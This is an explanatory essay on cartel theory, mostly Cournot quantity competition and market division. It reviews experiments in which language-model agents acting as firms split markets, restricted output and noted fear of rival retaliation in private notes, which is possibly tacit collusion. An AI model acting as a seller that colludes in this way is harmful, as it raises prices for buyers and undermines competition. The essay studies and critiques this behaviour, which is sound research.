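# Explicit messaging and market division among language-model sellers in quantity and multi-market games

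## Quantity competition, market division and cartel agreements

Collusion is coordination among rival sellers at the expense of their buyers. Price fixing is its best-known form, but sellers can also raise prices without agreeing on a specific price. They can all make their product scarcer by producing less, or they can stay out of each other's markets so that each buyer faces a single seller.

Language models can now act as firms in a simulated market. A program gives the model its costs and past sales, and the model replies with a quantity or a price. Some experimenters also let the models write to each other. Their experiments reopen an old question in cartel theory about what communication adds if firms could have coordinated without it.

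Firms collude explicitly when they send messages proposing or accepting terms, and tacitly when they only watch and respond to each other's behavior in the market. Standard theory gives this distinction little weight, because the same threats hold a cartel together whether or not its members have communicated. Working through one small market in numbers helps show where communication does matter.

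### Competing over quantities

In Cournot competition, named after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. The model suits goods that buyers cannot tell apart, such as crude oil, coal or wholesale electricity.

Two firms sell a product at a price of 100 − Q/2, where Q is their total output. If a firm has a unit cost of c and its rival makes r units, the firm earns a profit of (100 − (q + r)/2 − c) × q from making q units. This profit is highest when q = (100 − c) − r/2. The firm therefore makes 100 − c units if it is alone in the market, and half a unit less for each unit a rival makes.

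Now suppose there are two such products, A and B. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while Firm 2 makes B for 40 and A for 50. These numbers come from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), the first market-division experiment with language models. Demand for A does not depend on the price of B, and making more of one does not change the cost of the other, so each market can be solved separately. In the market for A, Firm 1's best output is 60 units minus half of Firm 2's output, and Firm 2's is 50 minus half of Firm 1's. Both conditions hold only when Firm 1 makes 46.7 units and Firm 2 makes 26.7, which gives a price of 63.3. The market for B has the same solution with the firms' roles reversed. Each firm therefore earns about 1,089 on the product it makes at lower cost and 356 on the other, or 1,444 in all.

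This is the Cournot-Nash outcome, at which no firm gains by changing its own output alone, and it is the benchmark for no collusion. The two firms could earn more by coordinating. When Firm 1 considers producing one more unit of A, it counts the half-point fall in price on its own sales but ignores the same fall on Firm 2's sales. A cartel would count both, so it would produce less and buyers would pay more.

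### Producing less, or leaving

The benchmark for full collusion is the joint-profit maximum, meaning the quantities that one owner of both firms would choose. That owner would make 60 units of A at Firm 1 and 60 units of B at Firm 2, because each product costs 40 per unit at that firm and 50 at the other. The price of each product would rise to 70, and each firm would earn 30 per unit, or 1,800 in total.

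Rivals practise market division when they leave each other separate products, customers or territories. The arrangement just described is a full split. Under output restriction, both firms keep selling in a market but produce less than they would in competition. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, draw a similar distinction between coordinating behaviour within a market and coordinating which markets to enter. They point out that a market-dividing cartel is simple to police because it only needs to monitor which firms enter which markets.

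With these costs, restricting output is a poor substitute for dividing the market. If the firms agree that each will make the same amount of both products, the most a firm can earn is about 1,513, at 27.5 units of each, because the higher-cost firm still makes half of each product.

The second market gives Firm 2 a reason to leave A. If A were the only product, Firm 2 would give up 356 a round by leaving and get nothing in return. With two products, it gives up 356 in A but gains 711 in B once Firm 1 has left that market. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), the founding paper on such trades, sets out the conditions under which meeting in several markets helps firms cooperate. According to Neubauer's (1999) summary of the argument, differences in cost let firms develop "spheres of influence", but the extra contact is irrelevant for identical firms in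 identical markets.

Two measures distinguish these outcomes. One is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared shares of a market. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5, when they sell equal amounts, to 1, when only one sells. In the example, it is about 0.54 at the Cournot-Nash outcome and 1 under the full split.

The consumer surplus ratio (CSR) measures harm to buyers by dividing the consumer surplus in a run by the consumer surplus at the Cournot-Nash outcome. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, added up over all units. With a straight demand line, it is half of (100 − price) times the quantity sold. A CSR below 1 means buyers are worse off than under competition. For each product, the split cuts consumer surplus from 1,344 to 900, a CSR of about 0.67.

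Neither the HHI nor the CSR is enough alone. If the only seller of a product made 80 units, it would sell them at 60, below the competitive price. The HHI would be 1 and the CSR about 1.19. Two firms with equal market shares can also restrict output severely without the HHI showing it.

Part of the firms' gain comes from lower production costs rather than from buyers. The split moves production of each product to whichever firm can make it at lower cost, and that saving offsets most of the damage from the higher price. Per product, buyers lose 444 and the firms gain 356, for a combined loss of 89. A tendency to specialise under unequal costs may therefore reflect efficient production as well as collusion.

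### What keeps a split in place

A deviation is a departure from an arrangement that benefits one firm at its partner's expense. The obvious deviation here is to re-enter the market left to the partner. If Firm 2 is making 60 units of B, Firm 1's best output of B is 50 − 30 = 20 units. The price of B drops to 60, Firm 1 earns 10 on each of its 20 units, and its profit for the round rises from 1,800 to 2,000. The profit of Firm 2, which kept to the deal, falls to 1,200.

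If both re-enter in this way, each earns 1,400. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. Each earns 200 more by re-entering than by staying out, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both stay out than if both re-enter.

Repetition changes this. Suppose each firm follows a grim trigger strategy, respecting the split as long as the other does and returning permanently to the Cournot-Nash outcome after any deviation. The threat is credible because, once both firms are competing again, neither can do better by changing only its own action. A firm that re-enters now gains 200 once and loses 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 in every later round.

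Whether that is a bad bargain depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a unit of profit in the next round. If the game might stop after any round, δ also reflects the chance that it continues. Staying in the split is worth 1,800/(1 − δ), and re-entering is worth 2,000 + 1,444δ/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large when δ ≥ 200/(2,000 − 1,444), or about 0.36. A firm can therefore do better by leaving its rival alone even if it values profit in the next round only slightly more than a third as much as profit in this one.

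The argument works only if the firms don't know which round is last. If they knew, both would re-enter in that round because neither could be punished later. Since the market division would then end whatever they did earlier, they would also have no reason to stay out in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

If both firms' costs are instead 50 for both products, competition leads each firm to make 33.3 units of each product, at a price of 66.7, for a total profit of 1,111 per firm. Joint profit is highest when the firms together make 50 units of each product and sell them at 75, but it no longer matters which firm makes them. Whether one firm makes all the A and the other all the B, or each makes 25 units of both, each firm earns 1,250 and buyers are equally badly off, with a CSR of 0.56.

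A firm gains more by breaking the market split than by breaking the quota. A firm shut out of a product can re-enter with 25 units and earn 312.5. A firm with a quota of 25 units in each market can raise both to 37.5, but gains half as much, 156.25 in total. Punishment costs the firm 139 a round in both cases. Sustaining the split therefore requires a discount factor of at least 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the quota.

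| Arrangement | Each firm's units of the two products | Price | Profit per firm | HHI | CSR | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 40 and 50, Cournot-Nash | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0.54 | 1 | any |
| Costs 40 and 50, full split | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Both costs 50, Cournot-Nash | 33.3 and 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 0.50 | 1 | any |
| Both costs 50, full split | 50 and 0 | 75 | 1,250 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
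| Both costs 50, equal quota | 25 and 25 | 75 | 1,250 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The quota's threshold would be 0.53 with one product as well as with two, which is the irrelevance that Neubauer describes.

Belleflamme and Bloch (2006), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, compared the two arrangements, quotas and market sharing, in a Cournot duopoly where serving a market carries a fixed cost. Quotas are easier to sustain when that cost is low. Market sharing is easier to sustain when it is high, because returning to an abandoned market is then expensive. In the example, the switch comes at a fixed cost of about 74 per market per round.

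In the example, a re-entering firm takes its rival by surprise, whereas Byford and Gans assume that incumbents see an entrant coming and adjust before they sell anything. With quantity competition, this makes the split harder to sustain, because an incumbent that sees a rival arrive cuts its output from 50 units to 33.3, which leaves more of the market to the entrant. With equal costs and free entry, their formula gives a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.69. They also find that firms can always sustain a policy of mutual avoidance when competition between two sellers would leave them almost no profit, because an intruder then has very little to gain.

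All these thresholds are instances of the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. In the version the economist James Friedman proved in 1971, sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium does. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes players will reach, and permanent competition is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. No one knows in advance how patient a language model is, and Lin and colleagues suggest that its effective patience may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

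### Agreeing on a split and keeping to it

Firms that want to collude therefore have two separate problems. They must agree on how to divide the market (the coordination problem), and each must have a reason to keep to the agreement (the incentive problem). Firms can solve either problem without solving the other. Two very patient firms may have reason to keep to a split but never settle on the same one, and two firms that have agreed on a split may both break it.

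Unequal costs largely solve the problem of coordinating without communication. At the Cournot-Nash outcome, Firm 1 earns 23.3 on each unit of A and 13.3 on each unit of B, so it can see from its own margins which product to favour. Firm 2 earns more on B. Only one of the two ways to divide the products is more profitable than competing. If each firm took the product it makes at higher cost, it would make 50 units at a cost of 50 each, sell them at 75 and earn 1,250, which is less than the 1,444 it earns by competing. The cost difference makes the profitable split what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out to people who cannot confer.

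The same fact makes a silent split hard to interpret, because a firm that shifts towards its more profitable product without considering its rival also moves towards the split. But such a firm would not leave the other market altogether, since 20 units there would still bring in 200 a round. Complete and lasting withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence of coordination, though a firm might also stay out because it never worked out that returning would be profitable.

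Firms with equal costs have no such hint about which product each should make, because each earns 1,250 under either split. If they pick at random, they choose the same product half the time. If both make 50 units of A, for example, the price falls to their unit cost of 50, so neither earns a profit, and no one sells B. The equal quota doesn't require the firms to take different roles, and less patient firms can sustain it. We should therefore expect two firms with equal costs that collude without communicating to restrict output rather than divide the market.

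A single message could change that. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) is the standard treatment. In its simplest case, two colleagues want to dine together and have several equally good restaurants to choose from. One of them names a restaurant, and both go there. The message is self-committing because, if the listener believes it, the speaker wants to carry it out. It is also self-signalling because the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. "I will take A, you take B" works the same way between firms that have equal costs and both intend to split the markets.

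Talk may still fail to settle the division if A is the larger market, because each firm then prefers the split in which it gets A, and both may announce that they are taking it. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding which should enter a market with room for one, and found that cheap talk brings partial but never complete coordination once there is even a small conflict of interest. More rounds of talk help. Farrell and Rabin cite a result that, with enough rounds, each side can expect at least what it would get under the other's favourite arrangement, since it can always give in and let the other choose.

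In a single round of the example, no wording can solve the incentive problem. "I will stay out of B" is not even self-committing, because re-entry pays 200 more whatever the other firm does. In the repeated game, a promise to respect the split becomes self-committing if it is backed by the grim trigger and δ is at least 0.36. Farrell and Rabin consider such an offer between two Cournot duopolists: "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They point out that it still fails the other test, because a firm would like its rival to hold back whether or not it means to hold back itself.

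In this example, a firm risks nothing by making an insincere offer. Suppose the firms have been competing, and Firm 1 proposes the split intending to break it. If Firm 2 believes the offer, Firm 1 earns 2,000 in the next round instead of 1,444. Firm 2 then retaliates and both return to 1,444, so Firm 1 has gained 556. A patient firm would rather honour the deal, but an impatient firm would send the same message, so Firm 2 cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. Farrell and Rabin note, however, that the offer could become self-signalling if punishment left the cheat worse off than it would have been without any deal.

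Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters in practice. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a listener should disregard a promise if the speaker would want it believed whether or not they meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but suspect that talk will help anyway. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, thought that existing experiments and evolutionary models seemed to favour the more optimistic view when players know each other's payoffs. They also showed that Aumann's objection can hold fully when a player's payoffs are private. In their investment example, talk achieves nothing if a player who will never invest would still like the other to invest.

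Experiments with people partly support each side. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let pairs of players talk before simple coordination games. Talk moved play towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile where each player had a strict preference about what the other did. Rivals in a Cournot market always have such a preference, because each wants the other to produce less.

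Firms might talk about their costs instead of their plans, but these claims are also suspect, because a firm gains if its rival believes its costs are low and produces less. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) shows when such claims cannot carry any information in a one-round duopoly. It also shows that sending messages through a third party can sometimes make them informative when direct talk is not.

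A message can help with the incentive problem by spelling out the threat. Byford and Gans describe two newspaper publishers on the Murray River in South Australia. When the Waikerie company began selling its paper in the town of Mannum, a rival called Rural Press drafted a letter to its owners. In it, Rural Press said it wanted "to reach an understanding" about where each of them would publish, and that if Waikerie stayed in Mannum, Rural Press might have to expand into places it had not served before. The letter set out both the division of territory and the punishment, though Rural Press could have carried out the punishment without writing to Waikerie. Waikerie promptly left Mannum, and the Australian courts later fined both companies for an anti-competitive agreement. If Waikerie had never entered Mannum, there would have been no letter to serve as evidence.

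Competition law treats market division differently depending on whether the firms agreed to it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, plain agreements among competitors to divide territories or customers are almost always illegal and can bring up to ten years in prison. Silent parallel conduct does not by itself break the same law. Department of Justice lawyers explained why in the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, arguing that firms commonly act alike in fully competitive markets too, often efficiently. In that case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court declined to infer a conspiracy merely because regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories.

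## The first market-division experiment: two silent firms, two products

Lin and colleagues designed the two-product market described above for language models to play. They released the experiment in September 2024 and presented that version at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In May 2025 they revised it with newer models and a different prompt. In both versions the firms could not communicate, but in some runs they still ended up with one product each, though it is harder to say whether that was collusion.

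### How the game works

A run lasts 50 rounds. Two copies of the same model play the firms, and each chooses a quantity of A and a quantity of B every round. A program adds up the quantities, calculates the two prices and sends each firm its results. The firms' instructions are to maximise long-run profit, but they don't include the number of rounds, so neither firm can plan to break an arrangement in the last one.

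Each firm sees the last 15 rounds of quantities, prices, market shares and profits, but not its rival's profits. It can work out its rival's sales from its own sales and market share. For example, a firm that sold 30 units and had 60 percent of the market knows that the other sold 20. A firm with a market to itself would notice at once if its share fell below 100 percent.

The models have no memory between rounds, so each firm keeps two files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, which it rewrites every round and reads in the next. Its rival never sees them. Lin and colleagues took this method from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which reports an experiment where two language-model firms set prices, also without communicating.

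The revised version used six models: OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their developers have all released stronger models since, so the results show how models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved.

Lin and colleagues always paired a model with a copy of itself, so that they could put the outcome down to the model and not to the match-up. The price of this choice is that two copies with mirror-image costs will probably reason alike, which helps anyone trying to coordinate without speaking. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, makes the same point about price-setting firms: a common focal price is easier to find, and a rival's reactions are easier to predict, when the rival shares one's own decision rule. (In Lee's own silent pricing game, though, markets with mixed models were about as collusive on average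 as markets with one.)

The experiment used three cost settings. The last three columns below are calculated from the demand and cost figures. The final column gives the saving if the lower-cost firm took over everything its rival makes under competition.

| Unit costs of the two products | Models | HHI under competition | CSR under a full split | Production cost saved, per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
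| 40 and 50 | All six, plus GPT-4.1 at three temperatures | 0.54 | 0.67 | 267 |
| 50 and 50 | All six, plus GPT-4.1 at three temperatures | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 49 and 50 | GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 33 |

### What the firms did

The clearest result comes from a GPT-4.1 run with costs of 40 and 50, which Lin and colleagues present as representative. Each market had a single seller (an HHI of 1.0), and the CSR was about 0.726, compared with 0.67 for a perfect split.

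Consumer surplus in this market rises with the square of the quantity sold. If output was steady, a CSR of 0.726 means that each firm sold about 62.5 units, compared with 60 for a monopolist and a total of 73.3 under competition. Selling the extra 2.5 units lowers a firm's profit by only about 3 out of a possible 1,800 a round, so GPT-4.1 had more or less found the joint-profit maximum.

The split alone need not have hurt buyers. If each firm had dropped the product that costs it more and made 73.3 units of the other, the HHI would have been 1, but the price would still have been 63.3. Each firm would have earned 1,711 instead of 1,444, only because the lower-cost firm would have made all of each product.

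Once the firms have divided the markets, buyers lose only when each firm cuts its output to the monopoly level. That step takes no coordination, because a firm alone in a market earns the most by producing 60 units, whatever it thinks about its rival. If there is collusion in this run, it consists of each firm staying out of the other's market.

Lin and colleagues report that many of the six models could divide markets and a few could limit production at the consumer's expense. So some models managed the split without doing buyers much harm. For example, in a run from the first version, which used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, one firm took over product A and produced the monopoly quantity, while the other took over product B and kept producing too much.

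Further runs tested whether the result depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. GPT-4.1 played five runs at each of three temperatures (0.2, 0.6 and 1.0) with costs of 40 and 50, and five more at each temperature with equal costs. The HHI and CSR differed significantly from the competitive outcome under both cost conditions.

With equal costs, theory suggests that silent firms should restrict output in both markets instead of taking one each. One run in the first version, with all costs at 50, appears to fit this prediction. Both firms' quantities drifted towards the monopoly level, but each firm kept making fairly similar amounts of the two products. The revised version reports a significantly raised HHI for GPT-4.1 with equal costs, which seems more like division, but this test is very easy to pass when costs are equal.

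Lin and colleagues used a circular block bootstrap to test whether the average HHI was above the competitive level, at the 5 percent significance level. Neighbouring rounds of a run resemble each other because each firm reads its own notes and recent history, so 50 rounds contain far less information than 50 independent observations. To allow for this, the researchers drew blocks of seven consecutive rounds at random, treating the end of the run as joined to its beginning, and combined them into 10,000 artificial runs.

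With equal costs, the competitive HHI is 0.5, which is also the lowest value possible with two firms. Any round with unequal sales raises the average, even if the larger seller changes from round to round. Two firms that kept missing the competitive quantities by a few units would therefore very likely pass a test for an HHI above 0.5. The CSR has no such floor, so a significant fall in it is more informative.

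This kind of bootstrap also assumes that all the rounds come from one stable process, which isn't true of a run that begins with both firms in both markets and ends in a split. And resampling one run can't be used to estimate how often another pair of firms would do the same. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of separate runs, and the temperature comparison has five per setting.

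### What the firms wrote to themselves

Lin and colleagues print some of the agents' notes, which suggest that a firm first gives up one product, then comes to treat the other as its monopoly, and then worries that returning to the first would provoke its rival. The notes come from different firms and different models, so they don't follow any one firm through a game. But the 40/50 market shows what a firm would face at each stage.

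If Firm 1 stops making B while Firm 2 carries on as before, Firm 1 loses 356 a round. Firm 2, now the only seller of B, does best by raising its output of B from 46.7 units to 60. It has no new reason to leave A, except perhaps a guess that Firm 1 will return to B if it doesn't. If the firms could exchange messages, Firm 1 could offer to leave B in return for Firm 2 leaving A. Without messages, it can only signal that offer by leaving, which Firm 2 could just as easily take for a mistake.

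The firms don't get there either if each keeps choosing the most profitable reply to the other's last quantities. They settle at the Cournot-Nash outcome, where Firm 1 still makes 26.7 units of B.

A simpler rule could also produce this split, though. An agent that keeps moving production towards whichever product earns more per unit will eventually make only that product, so two such agents with mirrored costs will end up making different products without considering each other. The first version's prompt may have encouraged this reasoning, because it described the job as allocating production resources between two products and capped total output.

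After each firm has left the other's market, it can easily find the monopoly quantity by trial and error, because its profit rises each time it cuts output towards 60 units.

The firm then has to resist going back for the extra 200 a round. If an agent writes that it should stay out because its rival would retaliate, it is describing the threat that, in theory, holds a cartel together.

That sentence may or may not influence the quantity the agent chooses. Lee, whose agents kept similar notes, treats them as descriptive and not as evidence of how the agents chose their actions, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its action.

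Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's notes affect its behaviour in their pricing game. They rewound a run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, so notes can change behaviour at least a little. Lin and colleagues didn't run a similar test, though they could have deleted the worry about retaliation from a firm's notes and seen whether the firm went back into the market.

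### Was it collusion?

The prompt did not tell the agents to collude, but it did raise the possibility of leaving a market. In the revised version, it states that producing none of a product may be justified. Lin and colleagues had a practical reason to state this explicitly, because agents in a separate game in the first version often wrongly assumed that they had to sell both products.

In that game, firms set prices instead of quantities, again with no way to talk. Each firm started with $8,500 and could invest its profits to lower its cost of making a product from $100 to $80 and then to $50. The agents' prompt said in capitals that they didn't have to sell both products, and suggested that if they couldn't match a competitor's price on one, they concentrate on the other.

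Even with that advice, the firms took one product each in only 2 of 10 runs. In 7 runs, one firm got so far ahead that it took over both products, and in the remaining run, both firms charged the same high price. The pricing game differs from the quantity game in too many ways for a close comparison, but these results show that permission to drop a product doesn't produce a split by itself.

The revised quantity prompt also recommends perturbations, or small changes made to see what happens. That advice ought to work against a split, since an agent that followed it would occasionally test the market it had left.

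The shared prompt seems worrying because any hint in it reaches both firms and can partly take the place of a message between them. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. Fish and colleagues got markedly different prices by changing a few lines about long-run profit and undercutting.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, report a similar result from a small two-product quantity game played by Google's Gemini. The firms divided the products completely after two rounds when the prompt was about efficient production, but had only partly specialised by the fifth round when it was about dominating the competition. Two rounds is hardly enough time to learn from experience that a rival will retaliate, so the prompt or the model's training seems a more likely explanation for the complete division.

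Unequal costs raise a more serious doubt, because specialising then makes sense for efficiency alone. Lin and colleagues partly answer this with the GPT-4.1 run at costs of 49 and 50, which they also describe as textbook collusion. In that run, a full split saves about 33 in production costs per product while buyers lose about 483, so efficiency can't justify much of the loss. Efficiency also can't explain why a firm would pass up the profit from re-entry, which is about 300 a round at these costs, compared with 200 when costs are 40 and 50.

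The unequal costs in the 49/50 run still hint at which firm should take which product. Either split pays better than competing. Each firm earns 1,134 under competition, about 1,300 if it takes the product it makes more cheaply, and 1,250 if it takes the other. A cost difference of one dollar a unit barely affects profits, but it is enough for two identical agents to work out how to choose different products. Only equal costs remove this hint, and the HHI test is weakest when costs are equal.

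Lin and colleagues' main argument for collusion is that, after the split, agents never re-entered a market they had left, although doing so would have been profitable in the short run. They infer that the agents understood that their rivals would retaliate, and compare the behaviour to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every threat would be worth carrying out if a firm had to act on it.

But no one forced a firm to re-enter, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its rival would have punished it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment in pricing and trading games. They copy a market partway through, force one agent to deviate for a single period, and compare its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the undisturbed copy.

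In the 40/50 market, a firm that maximised its current profit would respond to 20 new units of B by cutting its own output of B from 60 to 50. A firm that held its output at 60, or raised it, would be giving up profit to hurt the entrant. It could also retaliate by entering A, but entering A is profitable in the short run anyway, so identifying retaliation would require comparing the firm's behaviour with the undisturbed copy.

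A firm may also stay out of a market for reasons other than fear of retaliation. It sees only the last 15 rounds of history, so after 15 rounds away from B it has no sales figures showing what B used to earn, unless it copied them into its notes. The first version's prompt also told agents to lock in a strategy once they were confident that it was the most profitable, so an agent that had settled on one product might never reconsider. Over 50 rounds, habit could produce the same record as fear of retaliation.

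The word "never" may also be too strong. In one appendix note, Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans to re-enter a market. Claude may not have carried out the plan, so the note doesn't prove the claim false, but it does show that at least one agent still saw the other market as an option. If Claude did go back, the rival's next few quantities would be the nearest thing in the experiment to a test of punishment.

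Anticipating criticism, Lin and colleagues argue that "any realistic scenario" in which agents learn to collude at consumers' expense is enough for regulators to be concerned. They don't claim that every deployment will lead to collusion.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that there were few runs or that only some models restricted output, because a regulator doesn't need to know how common a problem is before looking into it. It's a much weaker answer to someone who doubts that the firms were colluding, because then the one scenario might not be an example of the problem.

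The experiment's realism is also debatable, because two copies of one model, with the same prompt and mirror-image costs, are about as easy to coordinate as any pair one could design. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two firms and two products. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) later paired models from different providers in a version of the same game.

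## Repeats of the market-division game with other models and prompts

The largest repeat of the two-product game came in January 2026, when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues needed a colluding market to test a system of fines on. Their baseline condition had no rules against collusion, so it repeats the silent game with newer models. The firms specialised again, but whether this harmed buyers is much less clear than the paper's collusion scores suggest.

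### Ninety runs with six pairings

The firms again could not exchange messages, and each firm's cost was still 40 in one market and 50 in the other, with the markets reversed for its rival. Like the first version of Lin and colleagues' prompt, this one capped output at 100 units per firm and advised agents to lock in an allocation. Agents saw the last 30 rounds of history instead of 15, so a firm that left a market could see its old sales figures for longer.

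The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each pairing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored the runs on specialisation and market concentration. They measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's quantities divided by their mean. With two products, the CV equals the difference between the firm's two quantities divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 for equal amounts to 1 for a firm that makes only one product. They measured concentration with the HHI. They calculated how far each measure exceeded its Cournot-Nash level, as a proportion of that level.

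A full split, with quantities of 60 and 0 units, has a CV of 1, compared with 20/73.3, or 0.27, at the Cournot-Nash outcome. The CV excess is therefore (1 − 0.27)/0.27, or about 2.67. The HHI rises from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86. A run falls in tier 4, "severe" collusion, if its CV excess is above 1.5, if its HHI excess is above 0.8, or if its CV excess is above 1.0 and its HHI excess is above 0.5. The full split meets all three conditions.

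The CV thresholds can be expressed as the ratio of a firm's output of its cheaper product to its output of its costlier one. This ratio is 1.75 at the Cournot-Nash outcome. Tier 2 starts at about 2, tier 3 at 2.8 and tier 4 at 5.3. A run's CV score is that of its more specialised firm, so one firm can put a run in tier 4 whatever its rival does.

The mean tier in the baseline was 3.1. Half of the runs were severe and another 21 percent were in tier 3. The average HHI was about 0.80, roughly the value if one firm sold 89 percent of each product. Specialisation was less uniform than in the first version of the original experiment, where Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported that it was nearly complete in all ten runs with these costs.

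| Pairing | Mean tier, baseline | Mean tier, written ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 |
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 |

Pairs of different models divided the markets about as much as same-model pairs, with average baseline scores of 3.2 and 3.0 respectively. With 45 runs in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher when paired with each other than when either was paired with a copy of itself.

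This answers the objection that two copies of a model might have coordinated in the original experiment only because they reason alike, but it gives little support to the claim that they were colluding. If each firm stays out of a market because it predicts its rival's retaliation, an unfamiliar rival should make that at least a little harder, whereas a firm that just shifts production towards its cheaper product doesn't need to predict what its rival will do.

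Price-setting games without messaging suggest some caution about this, because different models can collude there too, even with no cheaper product to shift towards. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one. Prices settled 21 percent above the competitive level, compared with 22 percent for two copies of the larger model, although the mixed pair took more than twice as long to reach that level. Collusion weakened much more when the firms had different time horizons (prices 10 percent above the competitive level) or when one firm couldn't see its rival's past prices (7 percent). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave both firms the same instructions and the same kind of data, so they tested only differences between models, which had the smaller effect in the pricing games.

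The choice of models in a mixed market may affect collusion more than mixing itself. In Lee's silent four-firm pricing game, mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive.

### What the tiers leave out

A tier contains no information about prices or total output. The table below applies the scoring rules to six possible outcomes of the game, using the demand and costs from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

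| Each firm's units of its cheaper and costlier product | Tier | Price | CSR | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Cournot-Nash) | 0 | 63.3 | 1 | 1,444 |
| 60 and 0 (full split) | 4 | 70 | 0.67 | 1,800 |
| 80 and 5 | 4 | 57.5 | 1.34 | 1,438 |
| 100 and 0 | 4 | 50 | 1.86 | 1,000 |
| 60 and 20 (both firms break the split) | 3 | 60 | 1.19 | 1,400 |
| 27.5 and 27.5 (equal quota) | 0 | 72.5 | 0.56 | 1,513 |

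Only one of the three tier-4 outcomes hurts buyers. The equal quota, which is plain output restriction and reduces buyers' surplus by 44 percent, counts as "no evidence" of collusion. A round in which both firms break a full market split still looks like strong collusion, even though the price is below the competitive price.

The third row is realistic because, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the first version of the original experiment often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, buyers do a third better than under competition, and the firms earn slightly less.

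Overproduction also undermines the main argument for collusion in the original experiment, that firms passed up easy profits by staying out of each other's markets. A firm whose rival makes 60 units of B gives up 200 a round by making none. If the rival makes 80 units, the firm's best output of B is only 10, and making 5 instead costs it 12.50 a round. If the rival makes 100 units, the price is already down to the firm's unit cost of 50, so the firm has nothing to gain by entering and would have reason to stay out even if it didn't fear retaliation.

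Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no prices or consumer surplus, so we can't see directly whether their severe runs looked more like 60 and 0 or like 80 and 5, but profits are indirect evidence. The two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about 27.6 times what they would earn in a single round at the Cournot-Nash outcome. A regulatory notice in the paper's appendix comes from round 25, so runs lasted at least that long. If they lasted exactly 25 rounds, the firms averaged about 10 percent more than they would have earned by competing, whereas a full split from the first round would have earned them 25 percent more. If they lasted 30 rounds, the firms earned 8 percent less than by competing.

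(The paper lists a "profit excess" of 26.63, which sounds enormous. It compares the profit of a whole run with the competitive profit of one round.)

Some of the shortfall must come from early trial and error and from the runs that never specialised much, so a minority of runs may well have ended in an effective cartel. But the average run did not come close to cartel profits.

The specialisation result has been replicated. A second team, using newer models from three providers and many more runs, found that silent firms with mirrored costs specialise well beyond the Cournot-Nash level, including with unfamiliar rivals. The evidence for the parts of the original finding that made it look like collusion (output near the monopoly level, buyers worse off, firms never returning to a market they had left) still comes only from Lin and colleagues' runs.

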